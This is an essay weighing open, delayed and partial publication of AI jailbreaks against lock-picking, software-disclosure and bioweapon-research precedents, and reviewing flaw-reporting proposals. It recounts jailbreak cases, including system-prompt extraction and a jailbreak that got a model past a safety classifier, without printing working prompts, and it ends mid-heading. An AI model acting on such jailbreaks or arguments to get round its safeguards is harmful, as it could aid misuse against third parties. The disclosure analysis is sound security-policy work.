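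The order also let Proven file an amended complaint if it addressed the concerns raised at the hearing. Instead, Proven dropped the case in July "without prejudice", so it may sue again, and no court has finally decided whether McNally did anything unlawful. The ruling shows that a company may struggle to get a quick order against a truthful video, but other judges don't have to follow it.

Lock makers have won such disputes before. In 1854 Chubb's foreman, John Goater, picked a lock made by Michael Parnell in front of a crowd at the Crystal Palace. Parnell claimed that someone had tampered with it, sued Goater for libel and won. McNally guards against that accusation by filming in one unbroken take. In one video he collects a new Proven lock from an Amazon locker, unpacks it on camera and opens it. People who film jailbreaks could similarly start a new conversation on an ordinary account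 and show it without cuts. That would have answered some of the doubts about InsideAI's robot video.

Dangerfield's *Proven Industries vs McNally* reports that one of Proven's engineers, who had never picked a lock, testified that he could open the company's product after watching McNally's demonstrations. Dangerfield sells lock picks and plainly enjoys the company's troubles, and he also wrote The Locksmith Journal's coverage. But the admission came from the company's side and hurt its case, so it is good evidence that a short video can teach a complete beginner to defeat a product.

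There is no comparable evidence that thieves learned from the videos. The harms Proven described were returned products, bad reviews and lost sales, according to The Locksmith Journal's *McNally vs Proven Industries Court Drama Gets Crazier*. But a few months is a short time to look for thefts, and a lock maker might not hear about them.

The company also reported that McNally's followers had sent death threats and racist abuse and had published people's private details. It gave this as a reason for asking the judge to seal nearly the whole court record, most of which was already circulating online. Nobody has shown that McNally encouraged the harassment. But a presenter with millions of followers should expect a few of them to harass the company's staff. Researchers who report to a small audience rarely have to consider this risk.

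The Locksmith Journal contrasts Proven with Medeco, a maker of high-security locks. When the lawyer and lock expert Marc Weber Tobias published a book on how to defeat Medeco's locks, the company worked with him to improve their next version.

### Where jailbreaks differ from locks

Lock makers can't update a lock that is already installed. Cheap locks of a type that experts considered inadequate by the late 18th century were still widely used throughout the 19th. Thieves can therefore use a published flaw for many years, but an owner who hears about it can at least buy a better lock. People who use a hosted chatbot can do very little to fix it themselves and depend on the company, so a short delay before publication is more valuable for a hosted model than for a lock, provided the company uses the time and the fix keeps working. Delay achieves much less for an open-weight model, because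 someone who wants to misuse a copy won't replace it with a safer version.

A jailbreak is usually easier to copy than an attack on a lock. Someone who read about Hobbs's method in 1851 still needed special tools, considerable skill and perhaps 51 hours, whereas anybody can paste a finished prompt. Once a working prompt is public, an AI company therefore can't use Bramah's defence that no burglar would ever have such favourable conditions. Proven's trailer lock is a closer comparison, as are the Kia and Hyundai cars that teenagers stole after watching videos on social media.

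A burglar also has to go to the place in person, can rob only one place at a time, and may be seen. Very few of McNally's viewers are both willing to steal and near a trailer with the right lock. A person with a jailbreak can misuse a model from another country hundreds of times a day. So even if lock videos have caused few thefts, posting working prompts to an audience of the same size could still cause a lot of harm. The difference is largest for harms that a model can complete by itself, such as making a sexual image of a real person. It is smaller for weapons, because building one still takes materials and a place to work. Unlike lock owners, companies that host models can look for misuse in their records and close the account, but nobody can do this for a copy running on a private computer.

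Finally, Hobbs and Dodd assumed that the owner of a weak lock would be the one harmed by it. That is often untrue of jailbreaks, because the customer may be the person misusing the model and the victim may never have used it. A woman whose photograph somebody turns into a sexual image can't protect herself by switching to a safer chatbot. Some people are still in the position of a lock buyer, such as a parent choosing a chatbot for a child or a business choosing a model for its customers, and they benefit from knowing which models fail most often.

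Tenants in a building with master-keyed locks are in between, because they depend on a lock the landlord chose. They can complain or move out. To do either, they need to know that the lock is weak, but not how to make a master key.

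## The case for showing jailbreaks openly

Some people who find jailbreaks believe that keeping them secret protects AI companies more than it protects the public. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous researcher who began jailbreaking models in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and within about four hours Pliny had posted a prompt that got around its safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). Anyone could use the prompt in ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

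### Why Pliny publishes

Pliny objects to companies deciding by themselves what people may ask a model. Pliny called this a slippery slope in a podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), and said, "I serve the people first." Pliny also uses jailbreaks to extract system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot, and publishes them. Pliny argues that more than a billion people now rely on chatbots to help them think, so they should get an "ingredient list".

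Pliny also thinks that safeguards achieve very little, because a serious attacker who can't get past them will switch to an open-weight model and retrain it. Pliny would rather prevent harm in the physical world, for example by restricting sales of the ingredients for a drug. Safeguards also get in the way of honest work. Pliny told TWiT about a chemistry professor who could no longer use Anthropic's Claude for harmless research because its classifier kept blocking him, so Pliny jailbroke Claude for him.

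Pliny also has a more personal motive, telling VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." But Pliny has also passed up money on principle. In another podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny recalled entering a public jailbreaking contest run by Anthropic and then demanding that the company release all the submissions. Anthropic added a prize of $20,000 or $30,000 (Pliny wasn't sure which) but kept the data, so Pliny did not compete for it.

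Pliny usually publishes jailbreaks, but has reported flaws privately to companies and held back one technique in July 2026. John V, who works with Pliny in a hacker group called BT6, told Latent Space that the group accepts contracts that forbid publication when it would otherwise miss the chance to test a new system.

Pliny and the researchers who object to NDAs make four main arguments:

1. Attackers already share jailbreaks with each other. Secrecy therefore does little to stop them and mostly keeps the public from learning how weak the safeguards are.
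2. Companies hurry to fix what embarrasses them and can put off what nobody else knows about. Researchers should therefore make flaws public.
3. Customers and lawmakers have to judge companies' claims that their models are safe. They can't do that without seeing the safeguards fail, so somebody should show them.
4. Some companies give outsiders no working way to report a jailbreak. A researcher whom the company ignores has no other means of pressure, so publishing is justified.

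### What attackers already know

Attackers share jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. John V said the Discord server that Pliny founded had about 40,000 members, so a technique posted there is not secret.

But attackers don't know every jailbreak. FAR.AI's testers, working from published techniques, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in the model within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The institute's experts probably knew or worked out something missing from the public material. If they had posted their prompts, they would have given attackers something new.

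Pliny replies that the attackers would simply have used an open-weight model, but concedes that this would be less convincing if the leading companies were far ahead of open-weight developers. Defenders can use even a lead of several months. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners at first so that large companies could strengthen their defences, and a public jailbreak of such a model could take away much of that head start.

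Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026) points out that refusals also matter more for some people than for others. An organised group that wants to build a bomb will find instructions elsewhere, but an easy answer might encourage an unstable person who had never thought himself capable of building one. Such a person is unlikely to belong to a jailbreaking forum but may well watch videos.

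Even if every attacker already had a particular jailbreak, that wouldn't mean the public needs the prompt. A demonstration that shows only the result is enough to tell people a safeguard is weak. Developers of safeguards do need the details. John V said that several AI security start-ups copy material from the Discord server to build their products. Sharing working prompts therefore has a real benefit, but these companies don't need the prompts to appear in a popular video.

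### Whether embarrassment gets results

Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer some evidence that companies respond to pressure. Anthropic requires secrecy from people who report weapons-related jailbreaks, but it lets anyone report a cyberattack jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA and publish it once both sides agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to the US government's intervention over Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle such reports, rather than to how dangerous the two kinds of jailbreak are. However, a government that can cut off access to a product has far more leverage than a video maker.

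Pliny, the most public jailbreaker in the world, has seen fewer good fixes than we would expect if embarrassing companies reliably led to them. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, as far as they knew, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks, since a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. In December 2025, Pliny was still surprised by how many techniques worked a year after publication.

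John V also cited a warning that Pliny had posted on X about how attackers could misuse AI agents. About 11 months later, Anthropic reported that attackers had done what the warning described. John V concluded that companies react too late. That may be right, but John V didn't seem to notice that a public warning from a famous jailbreaker had also failed to prevent the attack. There is no evidence that the attackers had read the post.

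Supporters can fairly reply that an imperfect fix is better than none. Pliny said some companies had trained their models on the published prompts and that those models were harder to jailbreak on the first attempt. The companies needed the prompts for this training, but Pliny could have sent them privately.

Showing the result of a jailbreak is usually enough to embarrass a company, provided people believe it. A well-known institute can announce that it jailbroke a model. An unknown researcher may need an outsider to check the prompt, as Mindgard did, but doesn't have to publish it.

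### What lawmakers and customers need to see

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a closed-door demonstration of what the organisers called jailbroken AI. A Department of Homeland Security research centre let them type in their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to a Politico report in the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

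The demonstration seems to have worked. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that members said it gave them new urgency about regulating AI. Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind", and August Pfluger called the demonstration very scary. But Pfluger already took the risks of AI seriously. Control Plane notes that the committee had passed his bill on AI and terrorism the previous autumn, and that he had asked for an official study of the subject a month before the demonstration.

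Nobody had to publish a jailbreak to achieve this. An audience could also easily draw the wrong lesson from the event. The centre's research compared an ordinary model with one altered to stop it refusing. When asked to plan an attack on celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, the ordinary model refused and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. This is good evidence of the danger of altered models, but it doesn't show that a company's safeguard failed. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so members couldn't have used the session to check any company's claims.

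Customers need to know which models were jailbroken, but a single clip doesn't show how often each model fails. Pliny said in December 2025 that they had never found a model they couldn't jailbreak. If that is true, a video of one failure does almost nothing to help a parent or employer choose a chatbot. Comparisons such as FAR.AI's are much more useful, and they don't require publishing the prompts.

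People may also know more than supporters of open publication assume. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the US, found that they could name a wide range of risks. Their gaps included harmful aspects of how companies develop these systems, which a jailbreak video would do little to explain. A system prompt obtained by Pliny might help a bit more, because it shows what a company told its model to do. But readers can study the prompt without learning how Pliny got it.

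### What a video adds

Supporters of open publication argue that many voters and parents watch videos but hardly any read security papers. They also say that people take a safeguard's failure more seriously when they see it than when they read about it. If both claims are right, publishing jailbreaks only in specialist journals fails to reach the people who could demand better safeguards.

Showing jailbreaks openly clearly reaches people, but it is harder to establish that it also makes the message more persuasive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* bases its recommendation on an experiment with short written stories, which the researchers kept similar in length and tone. They cautioned that vividness can go too far, as it may have with nuclear power in the television series *Chernobyl*. An older project, *Paper Summary*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each and concluded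 that media coverage could raise awareness of the risk of human extinction from AI. It used a lenient standard, counting any rise in a participant's estimate of that risk as an effect.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), from the University of Michigan, gives more precise figures, though on other subjects. Participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading a plain story, this made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It also shifted attitudes to satellite policy by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. So making a risk feel closer doesn't guarantee that people will change their minds about policy.

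None of these experiments compared watching a jailbreak with reading about one. They make it plausible that a video would persuade more people, but a well-made video could be just as persuasive if it were misleading, as InsideAI's robot shooting may have been. Some people won't change their minds whatever they see. In *Some have delusional optimism about [...]*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of demonstrations accepted this and suggested asking what share of government decision-makers a demonstration would influence, and at what cost.

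The type of harm shown probably matters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to children and jobs had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. A clip of a chatbot giving bad advice to a teenager's account might therefore move more parents than one about a biological weapon, and would be much safer to broadcast.

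People who are persuaded that safeguards fail can also disagree about what to do next. Pliny hopes jailbreaks will convince people to give up on guardrails, but Pfluger watched models answer without them and concluded that "guardrails need to be attached". Publishing a jailbreak to win support for freer models may well increase support for guardrails instead.

A jailbreak demonstration can persuade viewers even if they can't copy it. But trying a jailbreak themselves would probably convince them more than watching a stranger do it, which is a good reason to publish the prompt when the output is harmless.

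### When only a working prompt will do

The case for publishing a working prompt is strongest when a company ignores private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge such reports because a written record could help someone sue them.

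Researchers often don't report AI flaws because they lack legal protection and a proper place to send them, according to a paper by 34 specialists summarised by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech. Others tell only one developer. Even when a company has a reporting programme, an NDA may put researchers off. After OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent even if the company rejected their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

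Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before a fix. A chemical weapon made with its help would hurt people who had no part in ignoring the email. Their article puts pressure on xAI by describing its failure to reply, but leaves out the prompt. A researcher can also go to a journalist, a rival company with the same weakness or a government tester, so publishing the prompt is rarely the only way left to apply pressure.

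If all of that fails, a threat to publish might still work, as it did for Google's Project Zero, but only if the company believes it. A researcher can credibly threaten to release a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, but a threat to release one that makes it explain how to build chemical weapons is either a bluff or extremely reckless.

Another of Pliny's reasons for publishing the prompts themselves is that even well-known independent researchers struggle to get versions of models without safeguards, so they rely on jailbreaks to study what the models can do. Companies could give vetted researchers access instead, but they might leave out their critics. This is a good argument for sharing working prompts among researchers. It doesn't require a mass audience. It doesn't require immediate release either, since Pliny said Anthropic could release the contest data "on delay".

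A mass audience needs the prompt only if ordinary users are entitled to an unrestricted model. Pliny believes they mostly are, which is reasonable for some requests. The GPT-4o prompt got ChatGPT to write explicit song lyrics and give an opinion on an X-ray, both of which it would otherwise have refused. But Pliny specialises in universal jailbreaks, and a prompt that gets a model to write explicit lyrics may also get it to help with weapons.

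## The case for keeping working methods off mass channels

A company needs only one copy of a jailbreak to start work on a fix, so a private report helps it as much as a public video does. If a researcher posts the working prompt in a video with a million views, the prompt also reaches a million people, most of whom can't do anything to repair the model. Nearly all of them will do no harm with it. But if one viewer in 100,000 would misuse the prompt, to take an invented figure, ten people now have the means to do so, and most of them would probably never have found it themselves.

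This is an argument against showing mass audiences a prompt they can copy. It doesn't rule out telling them that a safeguard failed.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when each is right. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Swire wasn't writing about jailbreaks, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

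| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A comparable jailbreak disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Showing that a model fails, without the prompt, after its maker has denied it |
| Military | High | Low | Broadcasting a working weapons prompt that the maker already has |
| Information sharing | High | High | Giving a working prompt to several companies with the same weakness, at the risk of a leak |
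| Public domain | Low | Low | Repeating an old trick that companies have already blocked |

In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) explained why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but it stops working once survivors tell their friends where it is. Secrecy therefore fails when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers can do all of this easily, as can video-game players, who post the secrets of a new game almost as soon as it comes out.

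People who jailbreak chatbots can try thousands of prompts, see at once which ones work and post them on Discord. Swire's model supports Pliny on this point, because a company can't rely on its chatbot's weaknesses staying hidden.

But other parts of the model favour restraint. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attacks came from "script kiddies", who follow other people's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. He therefore saw a limited but real benefit in keeping a flaw secret until a patch was ready. He also reported that Richard Smith, a security expert, announced flaws abstractly enough that professionals understood the problem but most hackers couldn't reproduce the attack. A working jailbreak prompt gives script kiddies instructions with only one step.

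The value of disclosure also depends on who has to act on the information. Disclosure does more good when a flaw affects many outside users, nobody can warn only the well-intentioned ones, and no central authority can put a defence in place. Microsoft was in this position with its email program Outlook, because it couldn't tell millions of people how to patch a flaw without hackers hearing too. A company that hosts a chatbot can change the model on its own servers without telling anyone, so this reason for disclosure is weaker.

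Even supporters of openness keep passwords secret. The abstract of the 2004 article, which Farber sent to a mailing list (*Interesting article on security and disclosure*, 2004), mentions the importance of not disclosing passwords or the combination to a safe. A universal jailbreak is closer to the combination than to a description of how the safe works.

The model has a practical weakness. Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. He added that it is hard to know how well the underground market in flaws works. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many jailbreaks circulate privately either, so both sides of this dispute are partly guessing.

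### Why software's norms may not carry over

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics also borrowed arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that rules that work for software flaws might not work for AI research. They listed the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders.

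To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe started with what attackers would have had anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Members of jailbreaking forums would already have had many of the prompts, but most viewers of a popular video would not. Shevlane and Dafoe did not accept the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If every video maker posts a prompt because a rival might post it tomorrow, the prediction comes true because they all acted on it.

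Next they asked whether attackers would notice the publication, understand it and be able to use it. A video can show people who weren't looking for a jailbreak exactly what to type. The prompt alone gets an attacker much closer to making a sexual image than to building a weapon.

These factors led Shevlane and Dafoe to describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they can use the knowledge in it but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone is small when using the knowledge takes a laboratory, but it includes nearly everyone except the experts when anybody can use it, which they called the "script kiddie" case. A prompt shown on a screen fits that case very well.

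How much disclosure helps defenders depends first on whether the people who could fix the problem already know about it. AI companies often don't know about a new jailbreak, so reports are valuable, but they can learn as much from a private report as from a public video. Publication can also bring in more people to look for a solution, though very few people in a mass audience build safeguards.

The remaining questions are whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. A fix for a jailbreak of a hosted model spreads about as quickly as a fix for a software flaw, but it solves less of the problem because reworded versions of the jailbreak often still work.

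Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a voice they know. This reasoning applies more to what people do with a jailbroken model than to the jailbreak itself, since they were mostly concerned with research that attackers could use against the rest of society. They also set aside benefits unrelated to security, such as making companies accountable, and accepted that these could outweigh the harm.

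### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper catalogues such risks but doesn't weigh them against the benefits, so calling a jailbreak an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

Two of his categories match the levels of detail in a demonstration. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be a hazard, and a working prompt is such data. A general idea can also be a hazard, because a capable person can fill in the details, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. A demonstration that shows only the result therefore isn't always safe, since a specialist may need to learn only that an unexpected kind of request works.

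Bostrom's most useful addition is the attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which will work, so pointing out a good one helps them even if it was already public. This answers the common defence that a prompt shown in a video was already on a forum. The forum may have held thousands of prompts, most of them useless, and the presenter has picked out one that works and shown it working.

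He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. This is a reason for researchers to leave a prompt out from the start, since a platform that deletes it later may draw more attention to it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A company can limit the damage from most jailbreaks after it learns of the misuse, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a later fix is no use to the victims. People who favour restraint often point to the life sciences, where researchers have already argued about whether to publish information that could be misused in this way.

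In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Both teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread in people.

According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers, though the board had no legal power over them. The board in effect recommended a result-only demonstration. Its advice, announced in December in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), was that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other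 details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

The journals agreed, but *Science* insisted on a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The government couldn't provide a workable one. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. Both papers came out that year.

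The board had scientific reasons too. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the majority's view that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that someone could misuse Fouchier's paper almost immediately. But even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would let a reader build a virus with both properties. The board's general rule was to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a "significant and near-term risk", or no possible benefit could justify the danger.

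The episode supports withholding the most dangerous details, but also shows that withholding fails if the people who need the details can't get them. Getting the details to those people should be much easier for jailbreaks, because only a handful of companies need the prompt, while the flu details were needed by laboratories all over the world. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws.

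Biologists also restrict publication less than the comparison suggests. Holtcamp cites a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on papers that others could misuse. The US government has concentrated on controlling which experiments it funds, because a finished manuscript is hard to contain. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Nobody can control jailbreak research this way, because an amateur with a chatbot account can do it without a grant.

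A jailbreak may also be more useful to an attacker than a paper, since a model can answer follow-up questions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. A group with money and murderous intentions but too little expertise is probably the kind that a jailbreak would help most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some former members of Boko Haram said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. It is hard to measure how much a particular jailbreak would help such people, but posting it to find out would be reckless.

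### Open-weight models

No fix reaches the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the usual argument for publishing a flaw, that it leads to a fix, does not hold for those copies. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the replacement of master-keyed locks as an example of a fix that is hard to distribute.

This reason for secrecy is not decisive, because skilled users can retrain their copies, as Pliny points out. The prompt therefore matters mainly to people who can run a model but don't know how to retrain it.

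Swire's model also partly supports disclosure. Many businesses run open-weight models in their own products, and the maker may not know who they are or be able to install a defence for them. Swire expected disclosure to help most under these conditions. But businesses mainly need a warning that the model is weak and, if possible, a better classifier to run beside it. The people who build the classifier need the prompt, but a researcher can send it to them privately and announce only the result. This would give businesses most of the benefit without teaching everyone who has a copy of the model how to misuse it.

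### Secrecy, determined attackers and harmless prompts

Critics of restraint suspect that secrecy mostly protects companies' reputations. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose posting powerful jailbreaks, think current NDAs protect reputations more than public safety. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than was good for society. The criticism is fair, but it applies only to companies that conceal the existence of a flaw. A researcher can complain publicly without showing the prompt, as Barton-Cooper did about xAI. An NDA that forbids even this restricts much more than is needed to keep working methods off mass channels.

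Another objection is that determined attackers will find the jailbreak anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe answered a similar argument about state-run disinformation campaigns by saying that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The objection is still strong for models with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, because an organised group could easily find its own jailbreak. Secrecy might still stop a teenager or an angry former partner. It is much more useful for the models on which FAR.AI's testers found no jailbreak. Evidence on what people do with published jailbreaks would help to show how much secrecy prevents.

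A broad ban would also catch plenty of harmless jailbreaks. Biologists have found that close scrutiny can be limited to a small share of research. Holtcamp describes a screening of 3,444 project summaries sent to NIH, in which reviewers flagged 2.9% as possibly open to misuse. A rule for jailbreaks could similarly allow most funny or embarrassing clips.

It is hard to tell which prompts are harmless. Holtcamp recounts how researchers created an unusually deadly form of mousepox and published the work, although someone might use the same technique to make smallpox worse. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had the classified information needed to judge that risk. The biosecurity board did get a classified briefing on the flu papers, and its members still split 12 to 6. A video maker who hasn't tested what else a prompt unlocks, or had a specialist check it, is in a worse position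 to judge the risk than either group and can't safely assume that the prompt is as harmless as the clip.

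## The case for delayed and partial disclosure

Many researchers want the public to know that a safeguard has failed without learning how to get past it. They would report a jailbreak to the company first, then disclose that it exists and what it made the model do, and release the working prompt later or not at all.

A researcher can delay publication, hold back details, or do both. Google's Project Zero now announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, but withholds the details for months. Even Pliny, who usually publishes everything, announced in July 2026 that one universal jailbreak would stay private. People tend to believe such an announcement because of Pliny's track record.

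Software security has organisations that receive reports, pass them on and keep track of deadlines. AI has very few such organisations, so most proposals for delayed or partial disclosure are about creating them.

### Getting a report to every company that needs it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the paper Johnson summarised, is by 34 specialists, including Longpre and Klyman, and proposes that AI adopt three practices from software security. It says researchers should file proper flaw reports, and developers should run programmes to receive them and offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

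Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that a report should name the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and list the company policies that the model's behaviour violates. If the flaw appears in the model's answers, the report should also give its frequency. Jailbreak videos rarely include this figure, and without it nobody can tell a prompt that works every time from one that worked only on the fortieth attempt.

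They want a safe harbour because companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company could read broadly enough to cover ordinary testing. Under their proposal, a company would take legal action only if it had evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules. Researchers have some reason to worry. *Research Threats*, an online archive, had listed 75 confirmed legal threats against good-faith security researchers by July 2026, including Microsoft's threat over the Windows flaws that Nightmare Eclipse published.

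Longpre and Appel also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would forward each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and help settle requests for more time. A researcher can't easily do this alone, because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models and the public often doesn't know which products contain which model.

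Some of the same people have since built a tool for forwarding reports. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Organisations that receive reports said they needed to know whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, so they could judge which reports were urgent, but only two of the 12 forms included that question.

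Many researchers didn't know these reporting systems existed, and even those who did faced a lot of paperwork. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen companies could take a day or more. They think this is partly why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool rejects the report and directs the user to the authorities, because possessing the material can be a crime. Otherwise the user fills in six to 30 fields. The tool turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report, suggests recipients, and lets the user choose.

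By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, which is sensible because a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be a target for theft. But when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, which helped to improve the form, but there is no evidence yet that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

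Easier reporting also means more reports to sort. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to report jailbreaks, but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and to say clearly what counts as a successful jailbreak. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that the agencies wanted companies to have mature security and disclosure processes first, because companies without them might mishandle the reports. The agencies left open how public such programmes should be.

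### A clearinghouse with a time limit

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned with what happens after a company receives a report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers, so he has far better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A company that publicizes how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

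They ask developers to make four changes now:

1. Narrow their NDAs. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies.
2. Publish the standard they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
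3. Accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm, instead of opening a programme for a month or two to look for one kind of attack.
4. Share jailbreaks and defences with each other regularly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have an agreement to do this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check the identity of the person reporting, grade the jailbreak by a shared standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix it. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish and get credit, and would pay them a bounty from money the companies had contributed.

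It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them. Customers could use these statistics to compare chatbots. More importantly, the company that made the model would no longer decide both how serious a jailbreak is and when anyone may talk about it.

Longpre and Appel want companies to accept anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check everyone's identity. These checks would presumably deter Pliny and many other jailbreakers who use pseudonyms. The clearinghouse could instead accept reports from anybody and check identities only before paying anyone or sharing sensitive information.

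Longpre and Appel would send reports to the public after a delay, and their reports normally explain how to reproduce the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's NDAs would let researchers publish only a general description, even after a fix. For universal jailbreaks, the general description is the better choice, because people can often get around a fix by rewording the prompt. Publishing only a general description makes less sense for a prompt that just gets a chatbot to swear.

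### What Transluce promises to publish

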